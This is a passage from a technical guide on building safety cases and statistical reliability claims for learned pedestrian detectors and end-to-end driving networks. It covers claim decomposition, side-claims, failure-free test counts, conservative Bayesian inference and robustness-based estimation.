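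LLC3 leads to a numerical claim about pmi, which counts only misclassifications that affect safety. For localisation, Dong and colleagues mention the usual measure, intersection over union (IoU), which is the area where the predicted and true boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover. Bloomfield and colleagues show why IoU is a crude measure of safety. A box that is 41% too large in both directions has an IoU of about 0.5, and so does a box of the right size that is off by 18% in both directions. The oversized box can still cover the whole pedestrian, but the shifted one leaves about a third of its target uncovered.

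The timing claim overlaps with the classification claim. If the detector has to classify a pedestrian correctly in the birth frame, it can't be late. If it has a few frames to do so, an error in the birth frame may not matter. The tracking claim, "reliable enough to make decisions safe", describes what tracking is for, and no test could refute it until somebody states how often a track may break and for how long.

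### Writing a side-claim

The template's written description gives a side-claim for the first step but none for the split by function, so anyone who uses the template has to supply one. The side-claim states what must be true for the sub-claims to imply the main claim. A practical way to find it is to imagine that every sub-claim is true and the main claim is false, work out how that could happen, and write a statement that rules it out. The writer repeats this until no more counterexamples come to mind, and preferably asks a colleague to try as well.

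A good side-claim is strong enough to justify the step from sub-claims to claim, weak enough to be believable, and specific enough that somebody could prove it wrong. The side-claim "if the sub-claims are true, the claim is true" always justifies the step, but it is useless because it gives a reviewer nothing to check. "The detector never makes an error" is plainly false, though it would justify almost any step.

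The examples below are invented.

| What the step needs | Weak wording | Better wording | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The team considered all relevant failures. | Every detector error that could cause a collision or needless braking violates at least one sub-claim. | An error that violates none of them |
| Independence | The camera and the ultrasonic sensors are independent. | The ultrasonic stop fails for at most 1 in 1,000 of the pedestrians whom the detector misses. | Staged encounters in which it fails more often |
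| Equivalence | The copy on the test bench is equivalent to the detector in the vehicle. | For every image, the detector in the vehicle returns the same labels and boxes as the copy on the bench. | One image with different results |
| Representativeness | The test images are realistic. | The test images are a random sample of the birth frames that the camera will record in service. | 2% night images in the test set, 30% in service |

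The weak completeness wording describes the team's work instead of the detector, so it could be true even if the team had missed something. A record that three experts reviewed the list is evidence for the side-claim and belongs beneath it. Words like "adequate" and "appropriate" are a similar problem, because a reviewer can't tell what would count against a claim that uses them. TLSC2, the side-claim that the fault-tree study is adequate, has this problem.

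For independence, it is usually better to state the rate that the calculation needs. Full statistical independence is hard to establish and often unnecessary.

The detector in the vehicle only needs to do at least as well as the bench copy. If the bench copy runs on a slower processor and so drops more frames, good results on the bench may still support a claim about the vehicle, although the reverse would not work. The writer can then replace "returns the same" with "does at least as well as", which is easier to defend.

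Representativeness is probably the hardest of the four. Real photographs from the right streets could still give the wrong error rate if the mix of conditions is wrong. Many teams also deliberately collect extra images of rare conditions, which makes the "random sample" wording false. They can instead claim that the images are a random sample within each condition, and add a second claim about how common each condition is in service.

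### Does the split by function cover every failure?

The guide words from a hazard study are a convenient test of completeness. In their study of the underwater vehicle, Dong and colleagues applied "too late", "wrong value" and "no value" to the data that pass from the detector to the path planner. Qi and colleagues list "part of" and "as well as" among the most common guide words. Applying all five to a pedestrian detector gives this:

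| Guide word | Example | Place in the split by function |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | A pedestrian labelled as a lamp post, or a box a metre off | Classification or localisation |
| Too late | The first box appears when the vehicle can no longer stop | Timing |
| Part of | One box around two pedestrians | Unclear |
| No value | No box on a pedestrian | Unclear |
| As well as | A box where there is nobody | None |

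If the detector never draws a box around a pedestrian, the miss could count as a classification failure because there is no correct label, a localisation failure because there is no box, or a timing failure because the detection never comes. It can't be a tracking failure, because Dong and colleagues apply the tracking claim only to objects that the detector has already found.

Each engineer may assume that someone else is responsible for missed pedestrians. Suppose 1,000 pedestrians come into view and the detector puts boxes on 900 of them. Every box is accurate, prompt and correctly labelled, and the detector tracks all 900 pedestrians without losing any. If the team calculates its success rates from the boxes, the rates for accuracy, promptness, labelling and tracking are all 100%, although the detector has missed one pedestrian in ten. A team that borrows its test methods from classification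 can easily make this mistake, because a pure classifier always returns a label, so the tests may have no category for "nothing". The remedy is to calculate every rate from the pedestrians who were really there, and to state explicitly that a pedestrian with no box counts as misclassified.

An empty list can also come from a broken camera. Qi and colleagues include "no data from sensor" among the causes of erratic movement, and suggest a monitor that checks for blank images. A detector that finds no pedestrians in a blank image has made no error, so this failure belongs to the camera's branch of the fault tree. But the planner receives the same output as on an empty road, so the writer should check that the branch exists.

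False detections are a more serious omission. Every claim in the split starts with the birth of an object. If the detector mistakes a shadow on the road for a pedestrian, no object has been born, so the error does not count as a failure under any of the claims. A detector that reported a pedestrian in every empty street could therefore satisfy all four.

How much false alarms matter depends on the machine. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* identifies two hazards, missed pedestrians and "ghost braking", and assigns both to the learned component. Missed pedestrians are the more severe, but ghost braking can also kill, and the driver has no chance to counteract it. The system's main safety requirement covers both hazards by requiring the car to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Dong and colleagues take a narrower view in a traffic-light example, where reading red as green is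 critical to safety and reading green as red affects only performance. But a car that suddenly brakes at a green light on a busy road endangers whoever is behind it.

Many false detections involve real objects, which removes part of the problem. Bloomfield and colleagues summarise an older study of two detectors that sorted false detections by cause. Confusion with the background usually accounted for about 20% of them, and for 33% in the worst category, cars. The rest were misplaced boxes, duplicates and mislabelled objects. The split can cover most of these under localisation or classification, but it has no place for the background errors.

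The same failure can also be counted more than once. Suppose 2 pedestrians in every 10,000 never get a box, and the team records each of them under classification, localisation and timing. The three rates add up to 6 in 10,000. The delivery robot's perception budget was 5 in 10,000, so the team would reject a detector that stays within it. Tracking can add a fourth count if the team measures it with multiple object tracking accuracy, a common score that combines missed objects, false detections and identity switches (cases where the tracker takes one person for two different people). Counting only identity switches and gaps in tracks would avoid this.

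A pedestrian who walks behind a parked van and reappears is a harder case, because under the pixel definition that person crosses the threshold again. If this is a second birth, a missing box there counts under classification, and the gap in the track counts under tracking. The team has to choose one, and its choice also affects the number of births it divides by.

Double counting wastes effort but doesn't endanger anyone, because it makes the detector look worse than it is, whereas gaps can hide dangerous failures by making it look better. Bloomfield and colleagues accept overlap in their own split of requirements into well-defined, complete and valid because they need all three to cover every issue. The same priority makes sense here, so a writer who can't make the sub-claims both complete and free of overlap should choose completeness.

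A repaired version might look like this:

```
LLC2: The object detection is reliable.
  Argument: Decomposition by kind of failure.
    Side-claim: Every detector error that could cause a collision or
                needless braking violates at least one sub-claim.
    Sub-claim 1: Each pedestrian gets a correctly labelled box within
                 N frames of birth, except in a fraction p1 of births.
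    Sub-claim 2: That box is accurate enough for the planner,
                 except in a fraction p2 of births.
    Sub-claim 3: The pedestrian keeps the label, box and track until
                 out of view, except in a fraction p3 of births.
    Sub-claim 4: False detections cause needless braking at most
                 r times per hour.
```

The team counts each pedestrian once, under the first sub-claim that fails, so the three fractions don't overlap and can be added. False detections involve no pedestrian to count, so the team must measure them as a rate per hour, which it can't simply add to the fractions. A drawback of merging classification with timing is that the detector then has several frames in which to succeed, whereas pmi applies to a single image. A team that wants to keep the simpler measure can leave LLC3 as it is, count a missing box as an error, and accept that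 the detector would have corrected some of these errors a frame later.

### Other ways to split the claim

Function is only one basis for a split, and each basis has its own blind spot.

| Split by | Example of a sub-claim | What it makes visible | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | The detector classifies pedestrians correctly at birth. | Which part of the software needs work | Missed objects and false detections |
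| Property | The detector resists deliberate tampering. | Concerns other than accuracy | The situations in which a property fails |
| Hazard | The detector rarely causes needless braking. | The harm that each error does | The cause of the error |
| Operating condition | The detector finds pedestrians in rain at night. | Weak spots behind a good average | Rare combinations and borderline cases |
| Lifecycle phase | Competent people planned the tests. | The work behind the detector | How well the detector performs |

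Splitting the claim by hazard helps because it puts missed pedestrians and needless braking side by side. If the case contained only the claim about missed pedestrians, lowering the confidence threshold would seem to have no downside. The main weakness is that any gap in the hazard study carries over to the split.

Splitting the claim by operating condition helps because an overall rate can hide a dangerous minority of cases. If 95% of encounters happen by day, a detector that finds 99.9% of pedestrians by day and only 80% at night has an overall rate of 98.9%. But the number of combinations makes each one hard to test. Four kinds of lighting, five of weather and five of pedestrian make 100 combinations, so a test set of 10,000 images has an average of 100 for each. A detector that misses 3% of pedestrians in one combination has about a one in twenty chance of missing none in its 100 images.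 The study by Salay and colleagues had the same problem with crowded scenes, for which it had only 67 test frames. Splitting by condition therefore tends to show how little data the team has, which is useful to know but awkward to present in a safety case.

Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) propose the most elaborate alternative in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, a collaboration between the University of Warwick and the British self-driving company Wayve. They argue that the Adelard templates lack a general scheme for finding all the necessary arguments. Their own scheme has three levels. The first divides the vehicle's life into requirements, verification and validation, and the period after deployment. The second divides these phases into 15 stages, such as test planning and incident handling, mostly following international standards.

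At the third level, Chen and colleagues examine each stage under six headings from factory quality control: people, machines, materials, methods, measurement and environment. They redefine some of these for software, so "materials" means artefacts such as datasets, requirements and test results, and "environment" includes the organisation's policies. Measurement becomes a side-claim about the quality of the evidence under the other five headings. Each stage therefore has ten sub-cases, one for each of the five headings and one for its measurement, and the whole scheme has at least 150. The team fills in spreadsheets because drawing so many sub-cases by hand would be impractical.

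This scheme covers problems that a split by function would miss. For example, a wrong label in the training data might come from an untrained annotator or a confusing labelling tool, and the scheme has a heading for each. But a complete set of headings does not make the safety argument complete. A team could show that qualified people planned the tests with suitable tools and then discover that the detector fails in fog. Test results are only one of 150 entries, listed under the materials of the verification phase. The scheme also puts development of the component, which for a learned system includes training, within the requirements phase instead of giving it a separate phase.

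Chen and colleagues intend the claims to be mutually exclusive, but the stages overlap in practice. When they filled in the materials for the requirements phase, they marked two of its five stages as not applicable because another stage already covered the same documents. More importantly, measurement takes the place of the side-claim but doesn't justify the step from "people, machines, materials, methods and environment are all appropriate" to "the test planning is appropriate", as a side-claim normally would. It supports the quality of each piece of evidence instead. The argument relies on the reputation of the six-factor model to justify that step.

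A safety case can combine several splits. Splitting by hazard works well near the top, where the claims are about harm, with splits by function or kind of failure beneath it. Splitting by operating condition is most useful near the bottom, where test data directly supports the claims. Lifecycle arguments are best for supporting side-claims, such as the claim that the test set's labels are correct, because facts about people and procedures bear directly on whether to trust the data.

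### When there is no separate detector

All these splits of the detection claim assume that the vehicle has a separate detector, but some newer vehicles don't. Wayve's AV2.0, which Chen and colleagues use as their case study, has a single neural network that learns all the driving tasks from data and turns camera images into driving commands. The network may contain no list of objects that could be checked for a given pedestrian, in which case LLC1 has nothing to refer to.

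*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader version of this difficulty. Traditional safety cases divide the top claim into claims about components, processes and operating conditions, which works because engineers understand how each component behaves. Developers discover many of a large neural network's capabilities after training, so arguments that depend on understanding the components no longer fully apply. The paper covers AI systems in general, but its description fits an end-to-end driving network well.

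The lifecycle scheme still applies after this change because it never depended on a detector. In the Wayve case study, Chen and colleagues work through three parts of it: the documents of the requirements phase, the people who carry out verification, and the monitoring methods after deployment. The evidence includes approved requirements for where and how the vehicle may drive, a report that scores the quality of the training and test data, the CVs of the test staff, and audits of the monitoring methods. The data score is especially relevant because a network that learns everything from examples can't be much better than those examples. However, the published parts contain no claim about how often the vehicle fails to respond to a pedestrian, and Chen and colleagues consider their current qualitative measurements insufficient for complex evidence.

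Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, instead split goals by what the vehicle is doing, with scenarios such as being at an intersection, changing lanes, overtaking and reversing. They built a safety case in GSN for SimLingo, a research vision-language-action (VLA) model that drives in the CARLA simulator. A VLA model receives camera images and written instructions, and produces driving actions and explanations in words. The safety case uses two reusable patterns, one for rejecting dangerous instructions and one for accepting safe ones, and both split their goals by scenario.

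Yu and colleagues found the goals by extending the car industry's standard hazard analysis, which covers only hazardous events, to include "safe events", in which the vehicle correctly follows a harmless instruction. This gives the case something like the braking system's "if and only if". A vehicle that rejected every instruction would satisfy the first pattern but fail the second.

The case has a single perception goal, that SimLingo properly processes the information from its camera. Both patterns depend on this goal but don't develop it, and Yu and colleagues leave inconsistencies in perception to future work. Whether an instruction to reverse is safe depends on whether anybody is behind the car, so the model can't reliably tell safe instructions from dangerous ones unless it responds correctly to people around it. The counterexample test also shows a gap between these patterns and the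 claim that the vehicle is safe, because SimLingo could handle every instruction correctly and still run over a pedestrian while following a harmless instruction to continue ahead. The scenarios are manoeuvres, so they don't include darkness or rain.

A writer may want to use such a model's explanations in place of a detector's output, for example by claiming that the model has detected a pedestrian because the text mentions one on the left. This needs a side-claim that the driving actions depend on whatever produced the text. If they don't, the explanation could mention the pedestrian while the car continues at full speed.

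A more direct solution is to make claims about the vehicle's behaviour, such as "the vehicle slows down or stops in time for every pedestrian in its path, except in a fraction p of encounters". Much of the repaired split still applies. The vehicle may fail to respond, respond too late, start moving again while the pedestrian is behind a van, or brake for nobody. Birth still makes sense because it depends on how large the pedestrian appears in the image, not on anything inside the network. These claims are closer to what matters than a detector's error rate, and they remove the need to work out which misperceptions lead to crashes.

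They are also harder to test. An engineer can test a detector on recorded images, but a driving network's choices change what the camera records next, so testing one needs a realistic simulator or a real vehicle. Yu and colleagues openly state the simulator as a context of SimLingo's top claim, so the case would need a substantial substitution step before it applied to a road. Failures are also hard to diagnose, since the team can't easily tell whether the network failed to recognise the pedestrian or chose the wrong response.

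A developer could also add a conventional detector that triggers an emergency stop. The claims about classification, localisation, timing and false detections would apply to that detector, and the case would need an independence side-claim about how often it misses pedestrians that the main network fails to respond to. If both learned from the same images, they may well fail on the same people.

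## Stating the reliability claim as a probability and testing it directly

The claim LLC3, that the detector classifies each object correctly at birth, contains no number, so no test result could settle whether it is true. Dong and colleagues use a concretion block to make it precise. The new claim is that, with confidence 1 − α, pmi is at most P_req. The symbol α stands for the largest acceptable chance of passing a detector whose pmi is above P_req. For the delivery robot, with the P_req of 2 × 10⁻⁴ from its fault tree and α set at 5%, a testable version looks like this:

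```
LLC3: The detector classifies each pedestrian correctly at birth.
  Argument: Concretion.
    Side-claim RSC1: Every classification error that could contribute to
                     a collision counts as a misclassification in R1.
    Claim R1: With 95% confidence, pmi is at most 0.0002.
      Argument: Calculation.
        Side-claim RSC2: The test inputs are independent draws from the
                         robot's operational profile.
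        Side-claim RSC3: The robot runs the version that the team tested.
        Claim R2: The detector classified all 14,978 test inputs correctly.
          Argument: Evidence incorporation.
            Evidence: Report of the test.
```

The calculation takes three lines. Most of the work goes into the side-claims.

### The definition of pmi

Dong and colleagues define pmi, which they write as λ, as an integral:

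λ = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx, taken over all x in X

- X is the input domain, the set of all images that the camera could deliver.
- I(x) is an indicator. It equals 1 if the detector misclassifies image x and 0 if it doesn't.
- Op(x) is the operational profile, which gives the probability that x is the next input. (For continuous inputs it is a probability density. With a finite set of images, the integral becomes a sum.)

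The integral therefore adds up the probabilities of all the images that the detector gets wrong. Each error counts in proportion to how likely the robot is to meet that image, so an error on an image it will never meet adds nothing. The pmi is the share of errors in an endless series of inputs drawn independently from the profile. It adapts the probability of failure on demand, an older measure for safety equipment such as emergency shutdown systems.

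A detector's pmi depends on the setting in which it operates. Suppose the robot's detector misclassifies 1 in 10,000 pedestrians by day and 20 in 10,000 in the dark (invented figures, like all those for the robot). If 5% of encounters happen in the dark, pmi is 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.002 = 0.000195, just inside the target. If the dark share rises to 20% in December, pmi becomes 0.00048, more than twice the target, even though the detector is unchanged. Crowding could have a similar effect. According to *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025), misses probably become more common as other people and objects hide more of a pedestrian. The claim should state its operational profile as context, and the team has to reassess the claim when the profile changes.

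### Which errors and which inputs count

Because pmi counts only misclassifications that affect safety, the team needs a rule for deciding which ones count. The rule should be based on what the robot's planner does with each label and written down before the team sees any results. If the planner keeps the same distance from pedestrians and cyclists, confusing the two is harmless. Labelling a pedestrian as a lamp post is dangerous because the planner treats lamp posts as stationary.

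A team may also restrict errors by location. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) treats a missed car as hazardous only if it is inside a region of interest in the image. The restriction has to apply to the inputs as well as the errors. The robot's fault tree assumed 20 encounters an hour. Suppose these are with people who come near its path, and the test also includes 80 people an hour who pass at a safe distance, where errors don't count. A detector that misclassifies 1 in 1,000 of the people near the path would then appear to have a pmi of 1 in 5,000, which is the target.

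The team must also decide what counts as one input. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) explains that a trial can be a trip, a mission or a scenario, as long as the statistical assumptions hold at that level. The main assumption is that trials are independent. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that allows or blocks a car's planned manoeuvre. The paper counts each decision as one trial, however many camera samples went into it, and warns that even successive decisions may be linked. Dong and colleagues use only the birth frame for this reason, so that each object provides one input and the team can treat the inputs as independent.

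### Why thirty frames are not thirty tests

When a camera takes 30 pictures of a pedestrian in one second, the pictures are almost identical, so errors tend to repeat from frame to frame. The same problem affects the stopped-car calculation by Salay and colleagues.

Tracking results collected by Bloomfield and colleagues support the same conclusion. On MOT16, a public set of videos of pedestrians, the best tracker in their comparison missed 24% of object appearances. The test videos contain 759 tracked objects, each appearing in 240 frames on average. If the misses had been random, the tracker would have followed nearly all the objects most of the time. Instead, it lost 22% of them most of the time. Some of the losses may be due to the tracker rather than the detector, but Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that the figures cast doubt on any gain from checking an object in several images.

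R1 needs 14,978 independent inputs. Suppose the robot's team films 500 pedestrians for a second each, and the detector gets all 15,000 frames right. If the detector always gets either all or none of a pedestrian's frames right, the team has run only 500 independent tests. With 95% confidence, these support an upper limit on the error rate of about 6 in 1,000, which is 30 times looser than P_req.

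The choice of unit also affects what an error rate means. Suppose two detectors each see 1,000 pedestrians for 30 frames and get 30 of the 30,000 frames wrong, a per-frame error rate of 0.1%. Detector A gets 30 different pedestrians wrong for one frame each, and corrects each error a thirtieth of a second later. Detector B gets one pedestrian wrong in all 30 frames, and is much more likely to cause a collision. The per-object error rate, the share of pedestrians the detector never classifies correctly, is zero for A and 0.1% for B.

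Per-frame rates also give the most weight to whoever stays in view longest. Someone who sits on a bench for a minute appears in 1,800 frames, while a runner crossing the robot's path may appear in 20.

The error rate at birth counts each pedestrian once, as a per-object rate does, but judges only the first frame. If A's errors are equally likely to fall in any frame, its expected rate at birth is 0.1%, the same as B's. So pmi gives too pessimistic an estimate for A, which at least errs on the safe side. The tracking claim covers mistakes after the first frame.

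### How many failure-free tests the claim needs

If pmi is exactly p, the detector gets one random input right with probability 1 − p, and n independent inputs right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The team wants a test that a detector at the limit would pass with probability α at most:

(1 − P_req)ⁿ ≤ α

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − P_req) ≤ ln α. Since ln(1 − P_req) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

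n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − P_req)

A detector with a higher pmi is even less likely to pass, so the test's confidence level holds for every detector above the limit. At 95% confidence, n is roughly 3 / P_req.

For the robot, ln 0.05 = −2.9957 and ln 0.9998 = −0.00020002, so the team needs 14,978 encounters without an error. If one error occurs, the team uses the probability of at most one error, (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, and the required number of encounters rises to about 23,700.

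| P_req | Errors in the test | Encounters needed | Hours at 20 encounters an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0 | 14,978 | 749 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 | about 23,700 | about 1,190 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁶ (shared failures) | 0 | about 1.5 million | about 75,000 |

One robot working 12 hours a day could complete the first test in about two months, but the last test would take it more than eight years of continuous driving. Fifty robots working 12 hours a day could complete the last test in about four months, but the university would then have 50 unproven robots moving among its students, presumably each with a person walking beside it. Whether direct testing is practical therefore depends on whether the proximity stop tends to fail when the detector does.

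*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) explains that 95% confidence in this classical sense means that a detector with a pmi above the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that pmi is below the limit.

A detector that meets the limit can still fail the test. If its pmi is half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 14,978 inputs without an error. To have a 90% chance of passing, it needs a pmi of about 7 in a million, 28 times lower than the limit. A team that expects an occasional error should plan a longer test from the start that allows for one or two errors.

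### When errors come in clusters

Counting only birth frames removes most, but not all, of the dependence between inputs. Students leave lectures in groups, the same people use the same path every day, and an hour of fog affects everyone who walks through it.

Salako and Zhao model this with one extra number, the probability that another failure follows a failure. If that probability is 0.9, failures come in runs of ten on average, and the robot's detector, with a pmi of exactly 2 × 10⁻⁴, would pass the 14,978-input test 74% of the time instead of 5%. Its long-run error rate is the same, but the gaps between clusters are much longer, so the whole test can easily fall within one. The team would need about 150,000 encounters to bring the chance of passing such a detector back down to 5%.

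Opinion on how much the independence assumption matters has changed. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, reported a belief that its effect was negligible when failures are rare or absent, but called for more study. In 2022, Salako and Zhao found that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reports little or no effect in some scenarios and an effect too large to ignore in others.

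The robot's team can reduce the problem by spreading the test over many days, routes and kinds of weather, and by using one pedestrian from each group. If the test produces no failures, the team can't check whether failures cluster, so it should look for clusters among the errors of earlier versions.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference uses what the team knew about the detector before the test, which the classical calculation ignores. It starts from a prior distribution, which gives the probability of each possible pmi before the test, and updates it with the results. But few people could justify a complete distribution, and its shape strongly affects the conclusion when there are hardly any failures. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) warn in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that the priors usually chosen for convenience add unjustified assumptions.

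Their alternative is conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), which needs only three inputs:

- ε, an engineering goal stricter than P_req
- θ, the assessor's confidence before the test that the detector meets this goal
- p_l, the lowest failure probability that anyone could credibly claim

Infinitely many prior distributions fit these three numbers. CBI finds the one that gives the least confidence in the claim after the test. If there are no failures, this worst case puts probability θ at ε and the rest just above P_req, where an unacceptable detector is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. After n successes:

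confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − P_req)ⁿ]

Each success multiplies the odds in the detector's favour by (1 − ε) / (1 − P_req), which is slightly more than 1. The lower limit p_l has no effect unless a failure occurs. Given the prior, this confidence is the probability that pmi is within the limit, which classical confidence is not.

Suppose the robot's developers aimed for a pmi of 2 × 10⁻⁵, ten times better than P_req. Reaching 95% confidence then takes:

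| Confidence θ before the test | Failure-free encounters | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 4,150 | about 210 |
| 50% | about 16,400 | about 820 |
| 10% | about 28,600 | about 1,430 |

The classical test needs 14,978 encounters, and CBI needs fewer only if θ is above about 56%. Zhao, Salako and colleagues found the same pattern for cars. To show a fatality rate no worse than that of human drivers, the classical method needs 275 million miles without a fatality. CBI needs 69 million if the assessor is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than a human, and 476 million if only 10% confident.

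CBI also cannot support a claim stricter than ε, no matter how much failure-free testing there is, because its inputs give no reason to believe one. Failures sharply increase the amount of testing it requires. If p_l is 1 in 10 million and θ is 90%, a single error raises the robot's requirement from about 4,150 encounters to about 41,800, well above the classical figure of 23,700.

The usual objection is that θ is hard to justify. Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest looking at similar systems that passed similar checks and finding what fraction turned out to be safe. They mainly hope to justify θ through a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify by conventional means. This would help more with the robot's proximity stop than with its detector.

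Zhao, Banks and colleagues try to extend the idea to neural networks by dividing the error rate into three parts. One is unavoidable, because people disagree about the correct label for some images. Another comes from the choice of network design, and the third from imperfect training. Good work at each stage of development should reduce one of these parts and so raise θ, but this reasoning doesn't produce a value for θ. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the necessary prior knowledge is quite hard to gather for learned components.

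Salako and Muhammad recommend formal methods for obtaining expert judgements, which an American study of nuclear risks also used. They say that these methods make a judgement transparent and reproducible but don't uncover a single correct value. Assessors should therefore repeat the calculation with every value of θ they could reasonably defend. For the robot, lowering θ from 90% to 50% almost quadruples the size of the test. A team that can't defend a value well above 56% should use the classical test, which is simpler and needs no θ. In a safety case, θ should be a claim with its own support, which must not include the encounters the team then counts in n.

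Salako and Muhammad also show that CBI can be less cautious than it appears. Their monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by failing to intervene, and many logs don't record which happened. The distinction makes no difference if there are no failures. But after one failure of a known type, the worst-case confidence can fall to zero and stay there however long the monitor then runs without error. This happens if the assessor has set a lower limit on the total failure rate but not on the rate of each type, because the prior then allows for a good monitor that practically never has that type of failure. An assessor who ignores the types would wrongly conclude that a modest amount of further testing could restore confidence. The robot's team should therefore log whether each misclassified pedestrian had a wrong label or no box.

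### How the claim goes wrong

The first threat is test data chosen for convenience. Dong and colleagues point out that developers usually balance their training images so that the detector learns every category. A test set taken from the same collection will therefore not match the mix of categories in operation. Images recorded only on dry weekdays near the laboratory will also have the wrong mix. In the earlier example, a test done only in daylight would measure an error rate of 1 in 10,000 and miss the rate in the dark, which is 20 times higher.

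Deliberately difficult tests don't give the right rate either. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues distinguish testing to find faults from testing to estimate reliability. Hard scenarios suit the first purpose, but they can support an estimate only if the team knows how often each kind of scenario occurs in use. Covering every scenario on a list leaves the remaining risk unknown. Finding many faults may not reduce that risk much, because many of them may rarely cause failures. In one study of large IBM systems, over 60% of the faults would each have caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years.

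Another mistake is to retrain on the test set. If the team adds misclassified test images to the training data, the new version of the detector will probably pass, but only because it was trained on those images. The team therefore needs fresh test images for each round of retraining. Even with fresh images, repeated attempts weaken the result. If ten versions all have a pmi exactly at the limit, there is a 40% chance that at least one of them passes, so the safety case should report every attempt.

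Stopping when the results look good has a similar effect. Suppose the robot's team plans for 14,978 encounters, sees one error and extends the test to 23,700. Either length would be correct if planned from the beginning, but the extension gives a detector at the limit a second chance to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to 7.6%. Allowing another extension after a second error raises it to about 9.4%. The team should fix the length of the test and the number of errors allowed before it starts.

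Reviewers also have to find the pedestrians that the detector missed, and they can overlook some. If they overlook half of its errors, a detector whose error rate is exactly at the limit has a 22% chance of passing. Salako and Muhammad require reference answers that are determined independently of the system under test, but their model assumes that those answers are correct.

The result applies only to the version the team tested. Bloomfield and colleagues consider it probably infeasible to carry evidence over from earlier versions of a learned component, because nobody can explain what an update has changed. Zhao, Salako and colleagues offer a partial solution, in which the assessor states how confident they are that the new version is no worse than the old one. If the old version of a car has driven 69 million miles without a fatality and the assessor is 99% confident, the new version must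 still drive about 19 million miles. If the assessor is 80% confident, it must drive about 170 million, more than twice as many as the old version needed.

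## Estimating failure probability from robustness tests and expected use

Direct testing gets one yes-or-no answer from each image. A correctly classified pedestrian counts as one success, even if a little more noise in the image would have changed the answer. Dong and colleagues try to learn more from each image with a reliability assessment model (RAM), a statistical procedure that turns test results into an estimate of a failure probability. They test many slightly altered copies of each image and weight the results by how often such images will occur in use. This gives an estimate of pmi and an upper bound that can be compared with P_req in the safety case.

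Zhao, Huang and colleagues presented the first version of this method in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021). Dong and colleagues extended it and tried it on two robots. They also describe it as a source of the prior knowledge that conservative Bayesian inference needs. An assessor who could use it to show that pmi is probably below the engineering goal could defend a higher θ and shorten the direct test. But if the estimate of pmi is too low, the direct test will be too short.

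### Correct labels for altered images

The robustness of a network in a region η of the input space, for a label y, is the probability that it gives that label to an input from the region:

R(η, y) = ∫ I(x) Op(x | η) dx, taken over all x in η

Here I(x) is 1 if the network labels x as y and 0 otherwise, and Op(x | η) describes how likely each input is among those in the region. When y is the correct label, Dong and colleagues call this probability astuteness. The classifier that answers "dog" to every image has an astuteness of 0 around a picture of a cat. One minus the astuteness is the error rate in the region, which is needed for a reliability claim.

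A proof of pointwise robustness must show that no copy is misclassified. Dong and colleagues prefer to measure the proportion of misclassified copies because hardly any network could meet the stricter requirement everywhere, and every application tolerates some risk.

The team needs the correct label of every altered copy to count errors, but it can't label millions of copies by hand. Dong and colleagues rely on a pattern called r-separation, which earlier researchers found in common image datasets. In an r-separated dataset, any two images with different correct labels are at least 2r apart, where the distance is the largest difference in any single pixel value. In those common datasets, r is usually three to seven times as large as the changes that robustness researchers make. A slightly altered picture of a pedestrian should therefore still show a pedestrian, so each copy can take the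 original's label. This is less certain for a detector than for a classifier of neat, centred images, because a distant pedestrian may fill only a few dozen pixels.

### The four steps

Dong and colleagues demonstrate the procedure on a challenge from the rail company Siemens Mobility. Each input is a point in a square with sides of length 1, and a network has to assign it to a class, such as a red or green traffic light.

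The team first divides the square into cells. The closest data points with different labels are 0.004013 apart, so the team makes the cells 0.004 wide to ensure that no cell contains two data points with different labels. This gives 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells. The estimated separation can only shrink as more data arrive, because a new point may fall closer to the boundary. For a denser dataset of the same kind, the separation was 0.002001 and the square needed 250,000 cells.

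Next, the team estimates each cell's weight, which is the probability that the next input falls in that cell. Kernel density estimation places a smooth bump on every recorded data point and adds up the bumps. For one-dimensional data, the estimated density is:

Op(x) = (1 / nh) × Σ K((x − X_j) / h)

X_1 to X_n are the data points, K is the shape of the bump, and h (the bandwidth) is its width. A cell's weight Op_i is the density at its centre multiplied by its area, 0.000016. This step doesn't need labels, so ordinary recordings from operation are enough. The team measures the uncertainty in each weight by refitting the density to random resamples of the data and checking how much the weight changes.

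The bandwidth for the Siemens data was 0.2, a fifth of the width of the square. If data points covered the square evenly, bumps this wide would put about 29% of the probability outside it. An assessor should therefore check that the weights add up to 1, because the estimated pmi will be too low if they add up to less.

Changing the weights changes the estimate, as when the delivery robot's pmi rose because more of its encounters were in the dark. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another, so its estimated reliability depended heavily on the assumed mix of the two.

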